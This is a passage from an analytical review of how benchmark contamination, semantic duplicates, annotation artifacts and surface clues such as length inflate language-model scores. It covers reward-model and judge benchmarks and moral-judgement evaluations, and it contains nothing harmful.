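The effect of overlap also depends on what counts as a duplicate. One MBPP task asks for a function that computes the volume of a sphere, and its duplicate is a one-line function that does the same in another programming language. Nearly everyone who learns to program writes such functions, so prior practice is little reason to doubt that a model can write simple code. Of the 1,150 confirmed CodeForces duplicates, 63.2% posed a different problem that the same algorithm solves, and only 25.2% were close restatements or paraphrases in the same language. Recognising that a known algorithm solves an unfamiliar problem is arguably a large part of the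 skill that programming competitions test. But all of these duplicates would confound a claim that a model can invent new algorithms.

The language-model judge can both miss duplicates and accept non-duplicates. On 190 pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues labelled by hand, it missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which the training problem was more general than the test problem. For this reason, and because they searched only part of the data, they regard their figures as lower bounds. But the judge also accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates in some categories, and an item needs only one accepted match among 100 candidates to count as having a duplicate. If the two checks together accepted 1% of non-duplicates, with independent errors, then 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63% of items with no duplicate would appear to have one. The 75.9% for CodeForces is therefore less certain than the MBPP result, which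 this objection does not affect because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates.

Developers can use similar searches to clean training data. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes using string matching, a search for near-duplicates and an assessment of meaning to compare 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items. This is practical for a few thousand tasks, but searching pretraining text takes much more computation. Spiesberger and colleagues needed about two days on eight high-end processors to embed their sample.

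### Gains on items the model had not seen

To find out whether duplicates affect scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split each of three benchmarks in half. They finetuned Olmo 3 on copies or semantic duplicates of the items in one half, the "seen" half, together with step-by-step solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested the model on the original items in both halves, and on a control benchmark from a related area to see whether any gain went beyond the benchmark itself.

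| Finetuning data | Accuracy before | Seen half after | Unseen half after | Control, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR: exact copies | 66.0% | 87.9% | 87.3% | 28.3%, 27.7% |
| MuSR: same plots, new stories | 66.0% | 85.8% | 86.2% | 28.3%, 29.3% |
| ZebraLogic: exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic: paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | 50.1%, 49.3% |
| MBPP: exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | 55.3%, 49.2% |
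| MBPP: semantic duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | 55.3%, 67.0% |

On MuSR, accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves. Spiesberger and colleagues use the term shallow generalisation for gains that extend to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks.

The unseen half matters most for studying shared sources because Olmo 3 had not trained on any version of those mysteries, so it could not have recalled who the murderer was. It must have learned something that MuSR's mysteries have in common. Deleting every duplicate of a test item from the training data would not prevent this if other items from the same source remained.

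It is less clear what the model learned. Each MuSR story is built from a logical plan that gives suspects a means, a motive and an opportunity, and the model may have learned to look for these. It may also have learned to reason more like Claude Opus 4.5, which wrote the solutions. When GPT-4.1 mini wrote them instead, accuracy ended four to five points lower. Finetuning on the training texts most similar to MuSR's items hardly changed the score, which is evidence against a benefit from similar topics alone. But those texts contained no puzzles like MuSR's. A better comparison would have used new murder mysteries from the same generator, with no duplicates of test items.

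The other two benchmarks fit the pattern less well. On ZebraLogic, exact copies helped somewhat, paraphrases barely helped, and combining paraphrasing, reordering and name substitution lowered accuracy by more than 8 points. On MBPP, exact copies mostly helped with the copied items, while semantic duplicates helped almost equally with both halves and raised accuracy on the control benchmark, HumanEval, by nearly 12 points. That looks more like an improvement in programming than shallow generalisation. The "unseen" items in both benchmarks were also not entirely new, because Olmo 3's earlier training data contained duplicates of every MBPP item and copies of about half of ZebraLogic.

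Even on MuSR, the evidence that the gain stayed within the benchmark is weak. The control was TrueDetective, another set of mysteries, on which Olmo 3 scored 28%, compared with about 24% for guessing. A model's score on a test that is far too hard for it may stay flat even if its reasoning has improved.

These experiments used a high concentration of duplicates, so Spiesberger and colleagues also tested a rate closer to what they had found in the training data. About 40% of the top 0.1% of matches for an MBPP item were duplicates, which gives 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.0004, or 4 in every 10,000 training items. They applied this rate to MuSR. They trained one version of each model on 10,000 ordinary examples. For a second version, they replaced 500 of those examples with four semantic duplicates of each of 125 mysteries, and for a third, they replaced them with four exact copies of each. The table shows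 accuracy on the 125 unseen mysteries after ten passes through the data.

| Model | Ordinary data | With semantic duplicates | With exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3-7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

Semantic duplicates added 10 to 11 points on items the models had not seen, and all three differences were statistically significant. The result for Olmo is the least robust. Each mystery has two suspects, so 51.0% is about what guessing would achieve. After five passes, the versions with ordinary data and semantic duplicates scored the same, and part of the later gap arose because the version with ordinary data got worse.

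The rate is realistic for a single item, but it comes from simple programming tasks, not from MuSR, for which the search found no duplicates. All 125 mysteries had duplicates at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training data. The models are also small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and finetuning is much shorter than pretraining. The results show that duplicates can produce gains of this size on unseen items, but not how much of any leading model's score comes from duplicates.

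### What a paraphrase test can detect

Outsiders can't search most models' training data, so one way to check for contamination is to reword the test items and see whether accuracy drops. Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, did this for 47 public models on four benchmarks. Ranking the models on paraphrased items gave almost the same order as ranking them on the originals (correlation 0.997), and no model moved more than three places. Xiao and Cheng conclude that contamination is mostly similar across these models, so it raises scores without changing the order much.

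The first test of the method used models that other researchers had deliberately contaminated. Models trained on the original test items scored 18.7 points higher on the originals than on the paraphrases, after adjusting for differences in difficulty. For models trained on leaked paraphrases, the gap was −9.1 points, so the method missed them. Comparing scores on the paraphrases with scores on newly written items did detect these models.

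The method measures only an advantage tied to particular wording. A model that had learned what all of MuSR's mysteries have in common should do equally well on an original mystery and its paraphrase, so the comparison would not detect what it had learned. The high correlation is therefore little evidence that shared conventions don't affect scores. The models tested are also older, from families such as Llama 2 and Qwen1.5.

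Xiao and Cheng also tested models finetuned only on a benchmark's official training questions, and treated these models as uncontaminated. For an unseen test item, this is close to what Spiesberger and colleagues did, since duplicates of the seen half are just other items from the same benchmark. Xiao and Cheng count the resulting skill as legitimate, while Spiesberger and colleagues count it as possibly shallow. Either view can be right, depending on whether the claim is about the benchmark's type of question or about reasoning in general.

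### Training on the test task

A model can also gain an advantage from practicing a type of question, even if no practice item resembles a test item in content. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. They distinguish it from leaking test data and regard it as acceptable or at least unavoidable. Developers do it when, for instance, they add question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text.

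They compared 56 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. To allow for the fact that some models had used more computation in pretraining, they fitted this equation:

accuracy = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + error

Here C is the amount of computation, r is the accuracy of guessing, and c is the point at which models begin to do better than guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. The number of interest is θ, the lead in accuracy of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation. It was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

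Then they finetuned every model on the same practice data, which was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead fell to half a point on both benchmarks, too small to distinguish from zero. The older models had gained much more from the finetuning, presumably because the newer ones had already been trained on similar data.

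Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues checked whether memorised test items could explain newer models' lead by changing the format of the questions but not their content. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag by taking the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question. Newer models had no significant lead in this format, but they led by 12.0 and 11.4 points when the same questions appeared with lettered options. On MMLU, switching from lettered options to continuations removed nearly all of their lead. Memorised answers should have helped in either format, so the newer models' advantage was mainly in handling the multiple-choice format.

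The evidence is less clear for GSM8K. Training on 600,000 problems could teach a model mathematics as well as the format, and we can't tell from equal scores afterwards how much each contributed.

String matching can't find this kind of overlap, because the practice questions need not share any content with the test. In a related case, the training data contains the facts behind the answers. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) examines a task in which a model had to give the day of the week for Peloton exercise sessions. None of the Peloton records turned up in the training data, but 844 unrelated tables paired dates with weekdays. A filter that compared test records with training records would have passed all 844 tables, yet the model could answer from memory without doing any calendar arithmetic.

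### From formats to a community's habits

A forum's regulars can judge threads by the same habits even when the threads have no sentences in common. A filter that compares items, even by meaning, will therefore not detect a habit such as disliking people who mention money.

There is reason to expect models to learn such habits, because a community's habits help to predict answers and pretraining rewards learning regularities that do. The MuSR experiments show that training on some items can improve a model's answers to other items from the same source. The multiple-choice results show that a model can also gain from regularities unrelated to the content of any question.

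But this is an inference that goes beyond the experiments. In MuSR the plot determines the murderer, and in MBPP a program has to pass tests. These labels don't depend on who made them, so a model that learns to match them is at least learning to give correct answers. Spiesberger and colleagues did not test whether a model trained on one group's judgements also learns that group's prejudices or mistakes, and neither did the experiments with copies of test sets or multiple-choice practice. Forum threads also vary much more than mysteries from a single generator, which may make their common features harder to learn.

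A model could also learn patterns that come from the labelling process. If a forum adopts the verdict of its most popular comment, a model could learn which verdicts attract early votes. If a benchmark's labels come from the instructions that generated its items, a model could learn how texts written to those instructions tend to look. Both are plausible for the same reasons as learning the community's habits, but the experiments on copies, duplicates and formats did not test either.

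When the overlap is in format, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before the test. They compare this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at altitude had an advantage. Other runners then took up altitude training too. This remedy could make matters worse when the overlap is in a community's habits. If the practice stories came from the forum, every model would learn the forum's dislike of money and agree with the forum more closely without judging conduct any better.

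A finetuning experiment could test the inference directly. Researchers would take two identical copies of a model and train both on the same 5,000 stories, one with the forum's verdicts and the other with verdicts from a survey of people who don't use the forum. They would then test both on 1,000 new stories that each group had judged. The percentages here are invented:

| Model trained on | Matches forum verdicts | Matches survey verdicts |
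|---|---|---|
| Forum verdicts | 82% | 70% |
| Survey verdicts | 71% | 81% |

Both models would have trained on the same stories in the same format, and neither would have trained on the test stories. The 11-point gap between them on each set of labels would therefore come from whose verdicts each was trained on.

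## How far labels can be predicted without the intended construct

Researchers train a small program, called a construct-blind predictor, to predict the labels from features that cannot carry the construct, such as a text's length or number of commas. This check takes less compute than finetuning and needs only the benchmark. If the predictor matches 65% of the labels where guessing would match 50%, a model could also reach 65% without the ability, so only agreement above 65% is evidence of the ability. The 65% figure also helps to estimate the likelihood ratio for a high score.

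### Inference problems with half the problem missing

The method became well known in 2018 through research on natural language inference. Each item in this task has two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label records whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). Because the label describes a relation between the sentences, the hypothesis alone should not reveal it.

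Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. Its accuracy was 67.0% on SNLI, whose premises are mostly image captions, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, which covers more kinds of text, the figures were about 53% and 35%. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier clearly beat always choosing the most common label on six of ten datasets.

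The clues came from how people wrote the items. Crowd workers received a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. To write a contradiction, many used a negation such as "nobody" or "no". To write a neutral sentence, they often added a reason or purpose, which made it longer. For entailment, they chose general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". The example in SNLI's instructions contained similar words, which probably encouraged the workers to use them.

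Gururangan and colleagues then retested three leading models. The best labeled 86.5% of the SNLI test items correctly overall, 93.4% of those the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled correctly, and 72.7% of those it had got wrong. The model had probably learned some of the clues the classifier used, but a model that relied only on those clues would have failed on most of the items the classifier got wrong.

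The fault is in the selection of items, as in the earlier example of reviews whose length predicted the opinion. The clues don't make any label wrong. Deleting the easy items may not correct the fault. If researchers remove every contradiction that contains "no", the word becomes a clue that the label is one of the other two.

### What researchers tried next

One response was to collect harder items, written to fool a model. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) reports that hypothesis-only models did poorly on these items. But in two of the three rounds of collection, a model given both sentences scored about 43%, compared with 42% for hypothesis-only models. For a benchmark to be informative, the construct-blind predictor must score low and someone with the ability must be able to score well.

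Having language models write the items doesn't remove the clues either. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers trained on hypotheses written by one language model did much better on those written by other language models than on the human-written ones in SNLI. The models seem to share writing habits, so a model tested on items that a similar model wrote might benefit from clues that a person would not know.

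More recent benchmarks contain simple clues too. TruthfulQA tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, and its current version pairs a true answer with a false one for each of 790 questions. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) tried to tell the true answers from the false ones using six features, including the number of negations, the rate of hedging words and the answer's length. They combined the features with logistic regression, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the results. Without the questions, this classifier was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Leaving out the number of negations reduced its accuracy to 62.5%. Negations are a natural clue because the true answer to a question about a misconception is often a denial.

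To find out whether classifiers learn such clues, Namjoo and colleagues collected 131 new pairs in which the false answer had the negations, hedges and extra length. A classifier built on the language model Llama-3.2-3B and trained on all of TruthfulQA got 26.7% of these pairs right. When they trained it instead on 476 pairs chosen to weaken the clues, it got 45.0%. On 131 pairs written without regard to the clues, the two versions scored 63.4% and 61.1%. The first version evidently relied on the clues. But both versions were trained on TruthfulQA's labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a chatbot relies on negations when it answers the benchmark's questions.

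The clues can also carry over when one benchmark reuses another's examples. HaluEval QA pairs correct answers with invented ones, and the invented answers average 11.2 words while the correct ones average 2.3. Namjoo and colleagues report an AUC of 0.973 for their six features on this benchmark. AUC is the probability that a predictor ranks a random correct answer above a random incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. HaluBench takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, and the same features have an AUC of 0.971 on those examples.

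A stronger check uses a language model as the predictor but withholds part of each item. *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) applies this to questions about images by finetuning a model on the questions and answers in most of the test set, without the images, and testing it on the rest. Comparing this score with the model's score before finetuning separates what the model already knew from what it learned from patterns in the test set.

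### Labels that follow from how an item was made

Chen and colleagues connect these clues to what they call "provenance-inherited" labels, which record how someone produced an item rather than how anyone judged it. Such a label may well be correct, since a model told to exaggerate usually does. But if the instruction also makes the model write longer sentences, sentence length will also predict the label.

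Their extreme case is a set of 5,078 pairs of scientific texts, built by a group that includes some of the paper's authors. The group labeled one text in each pair as preferred based on how it had produced the pair. Surface features alone predict the preferred text in 99.6% of pairs, so a model could agree with nearly every label without being able to tell whether a scientific claim goes too far.

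*Auditing Stealth Sycophancy in Mental-Health Dialogue* (2026) reports a similar result for conversations labelled harmful, productive or neutral. A classifier that used only records of how each item was made, such as its source and template, reached a macro-F1 of 0.9946. Macro-F1 averages a measure of accuracy over the classes and has a maximum of 1. A model taking the test does not have those records, so this score measures how closely the labels follow from how the items were made, not how well a model could score without the intended construct. A second classifier used only counts of words and word pairs, which are available to a model, and scored above 0.92. Part of that score may reflect the construct, because a harmful reply probably contains some harmful words.

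### Validation power

To measure how much room a label set leaves for a real ability, Chen and colleagues define its validation power as

VP = human ceiling − agreement reached by the best construct-blind predictor

The human ceiling is how well people agree with the labels. If people reach 90% and the construct-blind predictor reaches 88%, VP is 2 points, and even a very high score is weak evidence about a model. If the predictor instead reaches only 55%, VP is 35 points.

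The result depends on which predictors researchers try, so Chen and colleagues chose three in advance. The first uses only the length of a response. The second uses ten numbers, such as the counts of line breaks and brackets and the rate of hedging words. The third uses sequences of three to five characters. Each predictor trains on part of a label set and predicts the rest. Related items stay in the same part, so no predictor is tested on items related to those it trained on. The researchers also repeat the procedure with shuffled labels to measure how much agreement chance alone would produce.

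VP also depends on whether the predictor evaluates one response at a time or compares two. Suppose people always prefer the longer of two responses. For history questions, the preferred response has 300 words and the other has 200. For arithmetic questions, the lengths are 30 and 20. A predictor that compares the two responses is always right, but one that evaluates each response alone needs a length cut-off, and no single cut-off classifies more than three of the four lengths (75%) correctly.

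Single ratings can also be easier to predict than pairwise comparisons. If people give recipes higher ratings than tax advice, a predictor that recognises recipes can predict single ratings fairly well, but this won't help it tell which of two recipes people rated higher. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that VP should use the same format as the model under test.

### Preference benchmarks

Chen and colleagues applied their predictors to five public label sets that researchers use to test judges and reward models. A judge is a language model that evaluates other models' answers. A reward model scores answers, and developers use the scores to train chatbots.

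*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains prompts that each have a right ("chosen") response and a wrong ("rejected") one. Its successor is RewardBench 2. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) contains pairs of responses that differ in small errors. HelpSteer2 contains human ratings of single responses. For MT-Bench, 58 people, mostly graduate students, voted on pairs of chatbot answers (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*).

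| Label set | Origin of the labels | Single responses, κ | Pairs, κ | Pairs, accuracy (chance is 50%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Side of the pair | 0.221 | 0.095 | 54.7% |
| RewardBench | Side of the pair | 0.303 | 0.249 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | Side of the pair | 0.200 | 0.248 | 62.4% |
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 0.300 | 0.348 | 67.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Human ratings | 0.068 | – | – |
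| The set of scientific texts | Side of the pair | 0.993 | 0.993 | 99.6% |

Chen and colleagues argue that the public sets looked sound when their predictors judged single responses, but much less sound when they judged pairs. That contrast comes partly from comparing kappa with accuracy. When both are measured by kappa, the labels in RewardBench and RM-Bench are more predictable from single responses than from pairs.

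The paired figures for these two benchmarks are probably also too low. Half the responses in each benchmark are correct, so RM-Bench's single-response kappa of 0.221 corresponds to an accuracy of about 61%. A paired predictor could apply the single-response predictor to both responses, pick the one labeled correct, and choose at random if both get the same label. It would be right when both labels are accurate, wrong when neither is, and right half the time when only one is, so its average accuracy would also be about 61%. That is well above the 54.7% that Chen and colleagues found. The same calculation gives about 65% for RewardBench.

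RM-Bench is still the less predictable of the two, partly because of its design. For most tasks, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o to write both responses, and they made each response in three styles (concise, detailed, and detailed with Markdown formatting). Chen and colleagues scored 3,981 pairs, exactly three for each of the benchmark's 1,327 prompts, so they probably compared responses in the same style. Such responses are often close in length. Concise mathematics answers average 319 tokens when right and 321 when wrong. The lengths differ more in the chat questions, where detailed answers average 351 tokens when right and 406 when wrong.

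Liu and colleagues also tested reward models on pairs in which the wrong response had the more elaborate style. One of the leading reward models of 2024 got only 46.6% right, worse than guessing. This is evidence that a good reward model actually relies on style.

### How a length control reversed the clue

Reward models often favour long answers, so a benchmark in which the right answer is usually longer would give them an advantage. According to Chen and colleagues, RewardBench guards against this by making the chosen response no longer than the rejected one. But a model can then do well by always choosing the shorter response.

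In the released data, the chosen response is longer in 40.3% of pairs. Always picking the shorter response would therefore match the label in 59.7% of pairs, if ties in length count as correct. A reward model that had learned to prefer shorter responses would score above chance without being able to recognise a good answer.

The 40.3% also means that the rule can't have applied to every pair. Lambert and colleagues name only one subset after length, and it contains 95 of the 2,985 pairs, so the control may not account for the whole reversal. For example, the right response in 490 of the safety pairs is a refusal, which is often shorter than the harmful text it is compared with. A better control would make the right response longer in half the pairs and shorter in the other half, by similar amounts.

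### Validation power for MT-Bench

Chen and colleagues don't give a human ceiling for any of the public sets, so calculating VP requires an assumption. Zheng and colleagues found that two people agreed on 81% of first-turn votes in MT-Bench when neither called a tie. If we assume that this is the ceiling, then

assumed VP = 81.0 − 67.4 = 13.6 percentage points

The assumed ceiling is 31 points above chance, and surface features account for 17.4 of those points, or more than half.

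A model can agree with voters more often than they agree with one another, because individual voters sometimes depart from the majority and a model can give the majority's answer every time. GPT-4, for instance, agreed with 85% of the human votes, while two voters agreed 81% of the time. If every voter sides with the majority with probability p, two voters agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 0.81 when p is about 0.89. A model that always gave the majority's answer would then match 89% of votes. At the other extreme, if voters were unanimous on 62% of questions and evenly split on the rest, two voters would still agree 81% of the time, but no model could match more than 81% of the votes. The ceiling is therefore between 81% and 89%, and VP is between about 14 and 22 points.

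On these figures, agreeing with 67% of the votes is no evidence that a judge can recognise a good answer. GPT-4's 85% is harder to dismiss, since surface features of this kind leave about 18 points unexplained. But those points might come from a convention that the three predictors can't detect, such as voters' preference for a particular tone. Adding predictors can only lower VP, so Chen and colleagues treat each value as an upper bound. Namjoo and colleagues also caution that a low score for their six features does not prove that a benchmark is free of clues.

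A clue helps a model only if the model has learned it. Chen and colleagues trained predictors on one label set and tested them on another. They could do this for only 2 of 20 combinations because the other sets use different kinds of labels. Kappa was only 0.157 and 0.109, so much of what the predictors had learned applied only to the set they were trained on. A judge is most likely to have learned such clues if its training data came from the same annotators or the same text-generating models.

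### Features that may belong to the construct

MT-Bench's human votes were the most predictable of the public paired sets, although Chen and colleagues had expected labels from independent readers to be harder to predict than inherited ones. They suggest their account may be incomplete, or people may largely prefer longer answers, but say they can't tell which.

Voters could also have a good reason to prefer longer answers. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) reports that short responses are more common among the rejected ones and argues that longer responses often contain more useful information. If voters choose a longer answer because it explains more, length is a sign of quality, and subtracting everything length predicts makes VP too low.

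One way to separate the effect of length from that of information is to lengthen an answer without adding information. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained lists and added a reworded copy of each list. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 in 8.7%. Showing the same pairs to voters would help show whether people like length itself. Even if they do, length is not a confound when the aim is to predict votes.

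Another problem is that a capable predictor may use the intended construct even when part of the input is withheld. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models the answer options to multiple-choice questions but not the questions. GPT-5 got 55.7% right on ARC, a school science test on which random guessing would give about 25%. In their written reasoning, the models sometimes picked the odd one out, but more often they recalled facts, eliminated false options or tried to work out the missing question. When they tried to work out the question and then answered correctly, the question they proposed had the same meaning as the original 83% of the time.

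Reconstructing a question from its answers takes knowledge and reasoning, unless the model has memorized the item, which Balepur and colleagues can't rule out. So a good score without the question doesn't always mean the benchmark is bad. A program that only counts words can't reconstruct a question, so its success is easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues' third predictor is harder to interpret because a sequence of five characters can contain a whole short word, and they acknowledge that it picks up some content.

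Labels can also be predicted from a substantive feature that does not measure the intended construct, such as whether an answer is correct. In FaithCoT-Bench, people judged whether a model's written reasoning had actually produced its answer. Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, found that answer correctness alone predicted these judgments with an AUC of 0.696. That matched or beat every purpose-built metric they tested, because 69% of the reasoning labelled unfaithful accompanied a wrong answer. A language-model judge did better, with an AUC of 0.782.

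They then tested right and wrong answers separately, so that correctness could no longer help predict the labels. The judge's AUC was 0.830 on right answers and 0.679 on wrong ones, where none of the metrics was detectably better than chance. Separate tests are more informative than subtracting one overall score from another, because they show where the judge can detect unfaithful reasoning and where the metrics can't.

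Nobody yet knows how much inherited labels inflate judges' measured accuracy. Chen and colleagues designed a comparison with new labels from people who wouldn't know how each sentence was made, but didn't carry it out. The 99.6% result shows that agreement with one label set is possible without understanding the construct, but it doesn't estimate how many judges get their scores from such clues.

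### Edits that should and should not change a verdict

A more direct test is to edit an item and find out whether the verdict changes when it should. The same idea applies to moral scenarios, but Chen and colleagues studied claims that might go beyond their evidence. A valid judge should keep its verdict when an edit leaves the construct alone, and change it when an edit alters the construct. They measure the two separately:

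S = share of construct-preserving edits after which the verdict stays the same

R = share of construct-changing edits after which the verdict changes

Neither S nor R is enough alone. A judge that always gives the same verdict has S = 1 and R = 0, while one that changes its verdict after any edit has S = 0 and R = 1. Averaging S and R would give both useless judges a score of 0.5.

For the construct-changing edits, a language model made claims broader or more confident. For example, it might change "may improve performance in this basin" to "may improve performance in all basins", or remove the "may". The construct-preserving edits changed only the formatting, the register or the order of clauses. Three people compared the original and edited versions without knowing which was which, and an edit counted only if at least two agreed that it had the intended effect. This left 246 construct-changing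 edits and 96 construct-preserving ones.

Seven judges from different developers graded the claims. Chen and colleagues turned the grades into verdicts by choosing a cut-off for each judge at which S was at least 0.90. On average, the judges changed their verdicts after 32% of the edits that altered the claim (R = 0.319) and 5.5% of those that didn't (S = 0.945), so they responded to the construct but missed about two thirds of the changes. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest R, at 0.561, and Llama 4 Scout the lowest, at 0.093. All seven changed their verdicts more often when an edit made the claim broader than when it made the claim more confident, with average R values of 0.383 and 0.262.

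S does not cover length, the clue that matters most in the preference benchmarks. Chen and colleagues also planned two kinds of edit that lengthened a sentence without changing its claim, but dropped them because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the claim had changed. An S of 0.945 is therefore not evidence that the judges ignore length.

R may make the judges look less sensitive than they are. A judge can give a strengthened claim a lower grade, but not one low enough to cross the cut-off. The annotators also had an easier task, because they compared the two versions side by side while the judges graded each sentence separately. People who had to grade one sentence at a time might miss some of the same changes, and the judges' 0.319 should be compared with the R of those people.

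## Moral judgement: agreement with survey ratings and Reddit verdicts

In research on moral judgement, the labels often come from ratings that psychologists collected in surveys or from verdicts on r/AmItheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Models have agreed closely with the survey ratings and, when the forum's users are nearly unanimous, with the forum's verdicts. Researchers have edited items from both sources to find out what the models were responding to, using edits similar to those that tested judges of scientific claims.

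### A correlation of 0.95 with survey ratings

*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 short moral scenarios with people's ratings. The scenarios came from five published papers and ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. The researchers first showed the model 16 other scenarios with people's ratings. Its ratings of the 464 correlated 0.95 with people's average ratings. In the one dataset where the researchers compared subgroups, the correlation was above 0.93 for every gender and age group.

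Dillion and colleagues had expected models to do poorly and called the result "just one anecdote". They suggested that moral judgements may be easy to predict because they depend heavily on a few prominent features of a text, such as a deliberate act, some damage and a vulnerable victim. The exceptions they describe involve competing loyalties. Unlike people, GPT-3.5 did not condemn coaches who rooted for the opposing team, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

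The oldest of the five papers appeared in 2015, so GPT-3.5 could have trained on at least some of the scenarios, and perhaps on their ratings. Dillion and colleagues checked whether it had merely memorised the scenarios, but such checks don't rule out that the model had learned how people usually react to certain phrases and gave little weight to the rest of the sentence.

### Thirty scenarios with new meanings

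Schröder and colleagues tested that possibility in August 2025. They argue that models generalise by wording rather than meaning. If so, a small edit that reverses the meaning of a scenario should change people's ratings much more than a model's.

They took 30 of the scenarios, rewrote them in a common format, and made a second version of each with a few words changed, or in one case a single letter. They recruited 400 Americans through Prolific and kept the 374 who passed an attention check. Each participant rated either the originals or the rewordings on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models each rated both versions ten times: GPT-3.5-Turbo, GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama finetuned on about 10 million human responses from 160 psychology experiments. The models were also given a few scenarios with ratings.

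People and models received the same warning that some words might be surprising but were not errors, so a model had no good reason to treat "shave" as a misprint for "shame". The table gives average ratings for four of the pairs.

| Original act and its rewording | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him / to shave him | −2.94 / 0.48 | −3.90 / −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully / rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 / −1.35 | 3.86 / 3.81 |
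| Finding an expensive briefcase and looking for its owner / its key | 3.36 / −0.47 | 3.64 / 3.74 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats / rats | −2.78 / 1.24 | −3.96 / −1.59 |

People's average moved from good to bad or from bad to good in 8 of the 30 pairs. GPT-4o-mini's average never did. Over all 30 pairs, the results were:

| | Correlation with people, originals | Correlation with people, rewordings | Correlation between own ratings of the two versions | Average change in rating |
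|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 0.54 | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.99 | 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.83 | 1.25 |

Centaur did about as well as the model it was built from, so finetuning on millions of answers from psychology experiments made no visible difference here.

Harding, D'Alessandro and colleagues had predicted the practical difficulty in *AI language models cannot replace human research participants* (2023), a reply to Dillion and colleagues. If a model gives a surprising answer to a scenario that nobody has put to people, a researcher has to ask people to find out whether they share the opinion or the model responded to some odd aspect of the wording. We can recognise GPT-4o-mini's −3.82 for shaving the elder as a mistake only because Schröder and colleagues asked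 new participants.

### How much the rewordings prove

Many of the rewordings are very odd. In one, a man stops his wife from leaving Earth and talking to aliens, and in another, someone closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. People disagreed more about the rewordings than about the originals. The standard deviation of their ratings, averaged over the 30 items, rose from about 1.6 to 2.2. Noisier labels are harder to match, which could explain some of the fall in correlation.

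The published figures are detailed enough to check this. If half of the 374 participants rated each version, every average comes from about 187 people and has a standard error of about 2.2/√187 ≈ 0.16. The 30 reworded averages have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so their reliability is

1 − 0.16² / 1.3² ≈ 0.98

The highest correlation expected from a perfect predictor is the square root of that, about 0.99. Disagreement among raters therefore explains almost none of the drop to between 0.46 and 0.64.

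Consider­ing only the original scenarios, a simple program could give +1 to those that describe a good act and −1 to the others, then keep the same scores for the rewordings. Its scores would correlate 0.99 with people's average ratings on the originals and 0.52 on the rewordings. GPT-4o-mini's correlations were 0.99 and 0.53, so by this measure it did about as well on the rewordings as a program that ignores them. Llama and Centaur, at 0.64 and 0.61 on the rewordings, seem to have responded to some of the changes, although with only 30 items the difference could be chance.

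People's ratings of the two versions had a correlation of 0.54. The correlations for Llama (0.80) and Centaur (0.83) were not significantly higher after Schröder and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons, which further weakens the evidence against those two models. The researchers then fitted lines to predict the reworded rating from the original one. For both models, separate lines for people and the model fitted significantly better than a shared line. This is good evidence that the models responded differently from people, but not that they ignored the meaning.

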